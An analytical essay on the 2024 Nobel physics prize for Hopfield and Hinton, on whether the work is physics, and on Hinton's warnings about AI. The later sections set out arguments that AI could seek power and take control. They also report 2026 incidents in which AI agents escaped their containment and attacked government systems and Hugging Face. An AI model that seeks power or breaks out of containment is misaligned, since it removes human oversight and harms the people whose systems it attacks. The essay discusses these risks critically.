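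His network has the same form as a spin glass, a disordered magnet in which some pairs of atoms have less energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. Usually no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. For example, if three atoms can each point only up or down, and every pair has less energy when its two atoms differ, at least two atoms must still point the same way. A spin glass therefore has many separate low-energy states. Physicists normally start from the forces between atoms and look for these states, whereas Hopfield started from the states he wanted as memories and looked for weights that would produce them.

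Parisi had recently solved a standard model of a spin glass, and physicists soon applied the new methods to Hopfield's network. They measured recall by the overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern,

m = (1/N) Σ σ_i ξ_i (over all N nodes),

where σ_i is the state of node i and ξ_i is its value in the pattern, both written as +1 or −1. If 95 nodes out of 100 are correct, m = (95 − 5)/100 = 0.9, while a state unrelated to the pattern has an m near 0. For a pattern of nothing but +1s, m is the same quantity as the magnetisation, which measures how far the atoms of a magnet line up. Below the storage limit of about 0.138 patterns per node, recall ends with m close to 1 for one of the stored patterns. Above it, m collapses. Bialek calls this a genuine phase transition, the kind of change that iron undergoes when it becomes too hot to stay magnetic.

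This is a result in physics by any ordinary standard. It also weakens an objection that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made in *Why did the 2024 Nobel for physics go to AI-related research?* (2024), a Reuters report in Fast Company Middle East. He said Hinton's work, even if inspired by physics, neither developed a new theory in physics nor solved an old problem in the field. Hopfield's model gave physicists a class of new problems, and their preprint server now has a category called "disordered systems and neural networks".

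Giansiracusa has a better case against Hinton. The Boltzmann machine does depend on statistical physics, because its learning rule follows from the Boltzmann distribution. But it led to a method for training networks, and physicists learned little from it about any physical system. Backpropagation needs only calculus. The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, who defended the prize in Scientific American, accepted that the connection with physics became "more tenuous" once researchers moved to networks whose signals run one way.

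The committee honoured Hinton for more than the Boltzmann machine. At the ceremony its chair, Ellen Moons, said that Hinton "pioneered the efforts to establish deep and dense neural networks", according to the University of Toronto's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton receives Nobel medal, diploma at Stockholm ceremony*. Training those networks still depended on backpropagation.

Some defenders appealed to the laureates' backgrounds instead. Matin Durrani of Physics World stressed that Hopfield is "a fully fledged condensed-matter physicist" (*AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, 2024). Hinton trained in experimental psychology and AI. Their backgrounds are weak evidence either way, since researchers can do work outside the field they trained in.

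Hopfield's own definition of physics is much wider. He once wrote that he grew up with two physicist parents and that to him "physics was not subject matter" but the conviction that one can reach a quantitative understanding of anything by taking it apart, working out how its pieces relate and experimenting on it. He called his Nobel lecture *Physics is a point of view* (Hopfield, 2024). But this definition would also cover a good deal of chemistry and physiology. Hopfield's 1982 paper easily meets it, while much of current AI might not, because engineers can build a network that works without understanding why it does.

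### Benefit to physics

The committee also argued that neural networks have become an important tool for physicists. The Higgs boson, for example, lasts only about 10^−22 seconds, so physicists have to infer its presence from the tracks and energy that its decay leaves in a detector. More common processes can leave similar traces. Physicists trained networks to pick out the rare patterns, which improved searches for the particle at the CERN laboratory in the 1990s. Networks were also used in the analysis that led to its discovery there in 2012. In materials research, physicists train networks to approximate slow quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between atoms, which lets them simulate larger systems. At IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole, researchers used networks to make an image of the Milky Way from neutrinos instead of light.

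Hinton's work does better than Hopfield's on this test. The IceCube researchers used convolutional networks, according to the Lamarr Institute's *2024 Nobel Prize in Physics Highlights Groundbreaking AI-Astrophysics Collaboration*. LeCun and others had developed that design with backpropagation. The tests therefore conflict, because backpropagation has probably helped physicists more than the rest of the laureates' work but has the least physics in it.

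But usefulness is a poor guide to what field something belongs to. Programming languages have helped nearly every branch of physics without becoming part of it. Subject matter is a better guide, but physicists have changed their minds before about which subjects count as physics. Bialek recalls that some once derided the study of solids as "squalid state physics", and that for decades general relativity was studied more in mathematics departments than in physics departments. However, solids and gravity are part of the physical world, as the brain is, so these examples make a stronger case for counting Hopfield's model of the brain as physics than for counting a training algorithm.

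Method is probably the fairest of the three tests. By that test, Hopfield's work is physics, and the Boltzmann machine is at least an invention made with physics. Hinton's later work on deep learning is mostly computer science.

### Nobel's will

Alfred Nobel left a prize for "the most important discovery or invention in the field of physics", while the chemistry prize was for a "discovery or improvement", according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Alfred Nobel's will*. The 2024 physics citation uses both of the will's terms for physics, "discoveries and inventions". Hopfield and Hinton could therefore win for building something useful instead of finding a law of nature. Ananthaswamy noted that earlier prizes also went to very good engineering, including lasers and PCR, the laboratory method for copying DNA.

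The laser and PCR precedents address the objection that the work was too practical for a Nobel Prize, but not Hossenfelder's objection that it belongs to a different field. A laser works by making atoms or molecules emit light in step, and PCR is a chemical reaction, so nobody had to ask whether the laser belonged to physics or PCR to chemistry. Inventions, like discoveries, must be "in the field of physics" to win the physics prize, and a training algorithm that runs on any computer does not obviously meet that requirement.

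### Did the Academy mean to honour AI?

At a press conference, Hassabis said he found it interesting that the committee had "decided to make a statement" with two AI-linked prizes, Davies reported. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told Reuters that the committee "doesn't want to miss out on this AI stuff". She called it "very creative of them to push Geoffrey through the physics route". Hall doubted that either prize fit its field, but she thought the work deserved recognition and asked how else anyone could reward it, since there is no Nobel Prize for computer science.

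Hinton had already won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for backpropagation and Boltzmann machines, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). So the lack of a Nobel Prize in computing explains the choice only if the committee wanted the Nobel Prize itself to recognise AI.

The Academy always announces the physics and chemistry prizes within days of each other, so the timing is weaker evidence of a joint plan than it looks. A separate committee prepares each prize, and both may well have noticed AI's importance in 2024 without coordinating.

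The physics committee's language is better evidence. Its scientific background document ends by calling machine learning a new item in humanity's toolbox, "which we can choose to use for good purposes", and an aid to a sustainable society. Moons said at the announcement that people are responsible for using the technology safely and ethically, as China Daily (2024) reported. Some of this is routine, since Nobel wanted to reward benefit to humankind. The Academy's 2025 announcement also mentioned future quantum computers and sensors. Advice on using the winning invention responsibly is harder to explain as routine and suggests the committee had present-day AI in mind.

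Baker won half of the chemistry prize for work that did not use machine learning, which is evidence that the prizes were not planned to honour AI. If the committee had only wanted to celebrate AI, it could have awarded the whole prize for AlphaFold2.

The central work in the physics prize was about 40 years old, as defenders can also point out. But its age supports critics too, because the committee could have honoured the same papers in 1995 or 2010, and the obvious change since then is the success of AI.

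There were no further prizes for AI in the next two years. The 2025 physics prize went to John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis for showing quantum tunnelling in an electric circuit large enough to hold in the hand (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2025* (2025)). That year's chemistry prize went to Susumu Kitagawa, Richard Robson and Omar Yaghi for metal–organic frameworks, molecular structures with large internal spaces that can store gases or capture carbon dioxide (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2025* (2025)).

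In 2026 Francis Halzen won the physics prize for his part in IceCube and its discovery of high-energy neutrinos from space (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026)). The committee had used IceCube as an example of neural networks in physics in 2024, but in 2026 the Academy credited Halzen's vision and the detector, and did not mention AI in its announcement. Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai shared the chemistry prize for reactions that favour one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026)). The medicine prize, which a different institution awards, was for a method of switching nerve cells on and off with light. V Shoba observed that all three prizes came two to four decades after the discoveries (*The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (2026)).

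These awards count against the idea that the Academy had adopted a policy of rewarding AI, but it could still have made a single deliberate gesture in 2024. The Nobel Foundation keeps nominations and the committees' records secret for 50 years, so direct evidence will not appear until the 2070s. For now, the most likely explanation is that the physics in the early papers made the work eligible and the success of AI made it important enough to win. If so, Pritchard was wrong that hype alone explained the award, but probably right that it would not have come without the AI boom.

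### Google and the question of who makes discoveries

Reuters also reported a concern that Google and other large technology companies can use their profits to outpace universities in AI research. Hassabis and Jumper worked at Google DeepMind, and Hinton had spent years at Google before resigning in 2023. When the prizes were awarded, US regulators were considering whether to break Google up. Giansiracusa called for more public investment, saying that much of the industry's effort goes into chatbots and advertising rather than the next breakthrough.

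The physics prize offers little support for this concern, because Hopfield and Hinton did their 1980s work before Google existed. Similarly, the Academy listed Devoret as a chief scientist at Google Quantum AI in 2025, but he won for experiments from 1984 and 1985. A laureate's current employer is weak evidence of who paid for the discovery. AlphaFold2 does support the concern, since a company laboratory beat academic groups that had the same public data. The final training run was cheap, so DeepMind's advantage probably came more from having a large team that could work on one problem for years. Public funders could support teams like that too.

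AlphaFold2 also raises the question of whether prizes for people still make sense when an AI system does much of the work. Some critics joked in 2024 that ChatGPT should get the literature prize next. Hassabis dismissed the idea that AI would soon be involved in every prize, saying that people ask the questions and form the hypotheses, and that AI systems "can't do any of that". By late 2026 this was no longer a fair description of AI systems.

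Under Nobel's will, the prize goes to "the person" who made a discovery. The Academy could apply those words fairly easily to AlphaFold2, because Hassabis and Jumper's team had built the program for one scientific problem and the program itself was the achievement. The words are harder to apply to a general-purpose system. If such a system solves a problem its builders never considered, in response to a user's short request, neither the builders nor the user made the discovery in the sense Nobel had in mind. The Academy could still honour whoever chose the problem and recognised that the answer was right, but in some cases that would be a small contribution for a Nobel Prize.

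## What dangers did Hinton warn of at the announcement and the banquet?

Hinton had been warning about AI for more than a year when the Academy called him about the prize. He resigned from Google in 2023 "to freely speak out about the risks of AI", according to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024). He also left partly because he was 75 and had always planned to retire, as he told Zhao (2025). The prize gave him a much larger audience for his warnings, and he began addressing it the same day.

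### The day of the announcement

Speaking by phone to the Academy's press conference on 8 October 2024, Hinton compared AI's likely effect to that of the Industrial Revolution, except that machines would exceed people in intellect instead of strength. He expected this to be wonderful in many respects, with gains in health care and productivity. But he said nobody has any experience of living with things smarter than people, and he was particularly worried about "these things getting out of control", according to ABC News' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics*.

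Physics World reported that Hinton distinguished between guilty regret, over something you knew was wrong, and regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances but which may turn out badly. He said he felt only the second kind.

In a phone interview for the Nobel website that day (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton Interview*, 2024), he contrasted AI with climate change. He said everybody knows that the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, and only the political will is missing. He had no "simple recipe" for AI, but he proposed that governments force big companies to spend far more on safety research, so that companies like OpenAI couldn't neglect it. The interviewer asked about the Asilomar conferences of the 1970s, where biologists agreed on limits to their genetic experiments. Hinton thought this was a good model but harder to follow, because AI has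 many more practical uses than cloning. The difficulty is serious because AI companies would have to give up far more money than the biologists did.

The University of Toronto held its own press conference later that day. Barely a minute in, after thanking his collaborators and students, Hinton said he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The student was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who joined three other board members in removing Altman in November 2023 (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud*). Sutskever quickly regretted it, and Altman was back within days. When reporters asked Hinton to explain, he said Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits".

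Hinton also called for many of the best young researchers to work on AI safety, and for governments to make large companies give these researchers the computing power they need, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*.

### Nobel week in Stockholm

Hinton gave his fullest account of the dangers in an interview on 6 December, published by Nobel Prize Outreach as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He distinguished the risk of people misusing AI, which he called urgent, from the risk of AI itself taking over. The misuse risks he listed were lost jobs and a wider gap between rich and poor, fake videos in elections, cyberattacks, and engineered viruses. He called it "crazy" for companies to publish the weights of large models, because others can then retrain them for harmful purposes. He also said phishing attacks had risen 1,200% in a year, probably largely because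 of language models, though the rise alone doesn't show what caused it.

Hinton was less worried about bias than many researchers are. A model trained on unfair parole decisions will repeat them, but engineers can freeze its weights and measure how unfair it is, whereas people change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring it. He thought the aim should be systems much less biased than the ones they replace, not perfect ones.

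Hinton warned that AI might take control from people. He said almost all leading researchers expect AI to become more intelligent than people, and disagree only about when. He argued that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good example he knew was a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to produce. Engineers can't simply program obedience into a neural network, because it learns its behaviour from data. They are left with roughly the methods a parent has, which are reward, punishment and, most of all, good example. He complained that companies instead train chatbots on all the text they can get, including the diaries of serial killers.

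Hinton and Hopfield have both argued, according to Physics Today, that such a system would seek control because a machine that can break a goal into subgoals will soon learn that more power makes almost any goal easier to reach. Hinton also thinks digital systems have a built-in advantage over people. Copies of one network can learn from different data and then pool the changes to their weights, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. In a question session reported in the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*, he said this had persuaded him that digital intelligence is probably "just a better form of intelligence".

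The comparison with babies and mothers is the weakest part of Hinton's case. Animals evolved to look after themselves and their young, and nobody knows whether training gives a network anything similar. The subgoal argument is better because it needs only a system with some goal, but it doesn't show how strongly the system would seek power, or whether training could remove that tendency. Hinton did not claim to know what would happen, and called both people who are sure that all will be well and people who think takeover is inevitable "crazy". He guessed that there was a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people in four to 19 years. A year earlier he had guessed five to 20 years, so he had adjusted the estimate only for the year that had passed.

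At a press conference the next day, Hinton repeated that he would do the same research again but wished he had thought about safety earlier. He was more definite about autonomous weapons than about AI taking over, saying "There isn't going to be any regulation there." He pointed out that European rules exempt military uses of AI and that the main arms-supplying countries are in a race, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024).

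### The banquet speech

At the award ceremony on 10 December, Astrid Söderbergh Widding, chair of the Nobel Foundation, discussed the physics prize straight after a peace prize for work against nuclear weapons. She said the atomic bomb was a reminder that people do not use basic research only for good, and called for international collaboration to manage AI and genetic technologies. Hinton spoke at the banquet that evening. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* prints the Nobel Foundation's text of his speech, which is about 250 words long.

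Hinton began with the benefits, saying that neural networks would provide highly intelligent assistants and raise productivity in almost all industries. He also said this kind of AI was better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning, but the best systems now do well at both. He said AI would be "a wonderful advance for all humanity" if people could share the gains equally, though four days earlier he had said that such gains are not shared equally and that it wasn't clear what to do about it. He was still worried in November 2026, when he warned that AI could create "a huge gap between rich and poor", according to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*.

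He then turned to short-term risks and described three of them as already present. AI had created "divisive echo-chambers" by showing people content that makes them indignant, authoritarian governments were using it for mass surveillance, and criminals were using it for phishing. The claim about echo chambers is the most open to dispute, because people also seek out views like their own without an algorithm. Cyberattacks have since gone well beyond what the speech described. Landymore (2026) recounts in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that by November 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and other companies had broken out of the closed environments meant to contain them and attacked government and corporate systems.

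Hinton predicted only that people "may" use AI in the near future to create new viruses and weapons that choose for themselves whom to kill. The danger from viruses was still a possibility two years later, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, again warned on 19 November 2026 that people could use AI to make biological weapons, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

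The last part concerned takeover. Hinton said the threat "will arise when we create digital beings" more intelligent than people, so he treated their arrival as certain. He then said, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," which is a good deal weaker than predicting that AI will take over.

In October 2026, Hinton said "it's all happened" of warnings once dismissed as science fiction, such as rogue agents learning to talk to each other. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, notes that the Guardian presented this remark alongside an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. The attack is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of current systems, but much weaker evidence that a future system would want lasting power.

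Hinton also said that "we now have evidence" that companies motivated by short-term profits will not make safety their top priority. He gave none in the speech, but his remarks in October suggest that he had OpenAI in mind. One company's record can't show how all of them will behave, and in 2026 Hinton told Kennedy that Anthropic worries more about safety than its competitors. But the pressure he described is real. When Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, it had not yet made a net profit and had committed about $1 trillion to infrastructure. Slowing down would be very expensive for a company in that position, however careful its managers were.

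Hinton made only two requests in the speech. He asked governments and international organisations to give the short-term risks "urgent and forceful attention", and he called for research on how to prevent the new beings "from wanting to take control". He named no law or sum of money and did not ask for a pause. His proposals in October were more specific. With the second request, he was seeking AI that does not want power, which is a different aim from restraining AI that does. This fits his view that less intelligent things seldom control more intelligent ones.

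### What the other laureates said

Hopfield was also worried, but he put more emphasis on how little people understand these systems. He said he was "very unnerved by something which has no control", according to Geo News' *Nobel laureate who helped create AI 'worried'* (2024), and joined Hinton in calling for a deeper understanding of deep-learning systems. At Princeton's press conference, he compared AI with gene editing a few decades earlier, when he and other scientists helped set ethical limits, according to Princeton University's *Princeton’s John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024). He also compared AI with nuclear energy and work on viruses, both of which can help and harm.

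Hopfield also feared what people might do with AI. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics for Work on Artificial Neural Networks* quotes him as "worried about a world of control". His examples were George Orwell's *1984*, in which a state watches everyone, and Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*, in which a laboratory invention freezes the world's water. He told Physics Today that few people were working on the biggest questions about neural networks "because nobody knows where to start".

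The chemistry laureates had taken public positions on AI's risks before they won. In 2023 Hassabis, like Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024 Baker helped organise a pledge in which scientists who design proteins with AI promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. It was far narrower than anything Hinton asked for, but laboratories could adopt it at once.

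### Objections to the warnings

Bernhard Mehlig, a physicist at the University of Gothenburg, told Physics Today that when scientists talk about computers taking over the world, people "take the imminent dangers less seriously". He said people are already using computer-written texts and fake images to deceive others and influence elections.

This criticism is unfair to the speech, because Hinton put the short-term risks first, gave them slightly more words than takeover, and asked governments to act on them. It has more force against the coverage. The University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*, a selection of headlines and reports, quotes his fear, from a BBC interview, that systems "might eventually take control". However, Mehlig gives no evidence that such remarks make people neglect fake images, and people can worry about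 both. The 2026 attacks by AI agents also fit neither side's division of the risks very well, because they were both a present harm and a loss of control.

Another dispute is over whether language models understand what they produce. Hinton is sure they do. On the day of the prize he criticised the school of linguistics that follows Noam Chomsky, which considers the idea nonsense because these systems don't process language as people do. He replied that neural networks handle language much better than anything that school has produced. That is true, but a system could outperform every linguist's program and still work quite unlike a person. The amount of text the models need is one sign of a difference. According to Physics Today, a literate 20-year-old has read or heard perhaps a few hundred million words, while large language models train on hundreds of billions.

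Hinton's warnings depend less than he implied on whether AI systems understand what they are doing. An agent that breaks into a company's computers causes the same damage either way. Understanding matters more to his forecast that AI will surpass people, but even that forecast depends on what the systems can do.

Critics also ask why anyone should trust an inventor of neural networks to predict their effects. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists, and any country that had followed his advice would have had too few. He has since conceded that he was wrong about the timing, though not about the direction. By his own account, he made the opposite mistake with superintelligence, which he long assumed was far away. His dates therefore deserve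 little trust, though his range of four to 19 years is at least wide enough to reflect that uncertainty.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." The two had shared the VinFuture Prize in December 2024. Huang objected especially to Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, which he called "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

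Huang's first claim is false, since Hinton predicted for decades that neural networks would work, when most AI researchers said they would not. That success is only modest evidence for Hinton's other views. As he told the Nobel interviewer, people who disagree with everyone else usually turn out to be wrong. Huang is right that no measurement produces a figure of 10% or 20%, but the same is true of a figure near zero. The bus is an imperfect comparison because staying off it means giving up little, while giving up AI would mean losing the medical advances Hinton expects. The comparison still supports precautions, and Huang may disagree less than he seems to. Constantin reports that in the same interview, Huang said AI laboratories that lack control of their systems should not release them.

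### Did the prize give the warnings more weight?

Hinton told the Nobel website he hoped the prize might make him "more credible" when he says that language models understand. In December he expected people to take him more seriously on AI's risks, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows* (2024). By then he was receiving many media requests and had been invited to discuss with Nobel Peace Prize laureates whether AI should decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He thought letting AI decide was a bad idea. Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute also used the award. In Aguirre's *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners* (2024), published two days after the physics announcement, the institute congratulated the laureates and pointed out that Hinton and Hopfield were both warning the public.

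This is evidence of attention but does not prove influence on policy. Hinton was already well known for his warnings, having told the television programme 60 Minutes in 2023 that he could see no path that "guarantees safety" (Fortune, 2024). It is hard to separate the prize's effect from the effects of his existing fame and AI's rapid progress. The prize was for work done in the 1980s, so it gave linguists no new reason to change their minds about whether models understand, and Hinton acknowledged in December that scientists still disagreed on this.

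In November 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that it might take a disaster to make world leaders pay attention, which suggests that the prize had a limited effect on governments.

### Hinton's views since the prize

In April 2025 Hinton said AI was developing even faster than he had expected, and he compared it to a cute tiger cub that might turn on its owner (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* reports that later that year he hoped AI could be given something like a mother's concern for her child. This idea builds on his example of the baby and his request at the banquet for AI that doesn't want control. It is more hopeful than anything he said in Stockholm, but the proposal doesn't include a method.

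By June 2026 Hinton was saying that beings much smarter than people would arrive soon (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). That October he told the Guardian that people were "creating alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. In an open letter published the same day, Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to record containment failures and set containment standards for AI models that can hack. This was much more specific than his request for "attention" in the banquet speech.

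In a further Guardian interview in November, Hinton said humanity might have been better off never developing AI. Two years earlier he had said he would do the same research again. The two statements are compatible, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly, but his regret about the outcome had clearly grown. He also predicted, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore explains that Hinton was imagining an AI-powered attack on energy systems, not necessarily a nuclear accident. The attack would cause a huge brownout and bring down the world's financial system or power grids for a long time. Hinton thought people could recover from it and that it might frighten governments into acting. This prediction is easier to test than most of his warnings because it has a deadline, the end of 2027.

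In a Channel 4 News interview later that month, Kennedy asked Hinton whether AI might exterminate humanity. He said there was "a significant chance of that", and he favoured slowing development down. Anthropic argues that it should keep developing AI in case China gets there first. Hinton was not convinced, though he was glad that the company at least warned of the dangers. By then even Altman had backed a call from Amodei to slow AI down. Hinton still rejected the label "doomer". He told Kennedy that people could do a lot to prevent the worst, but were putting far too little effort into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligent AI.
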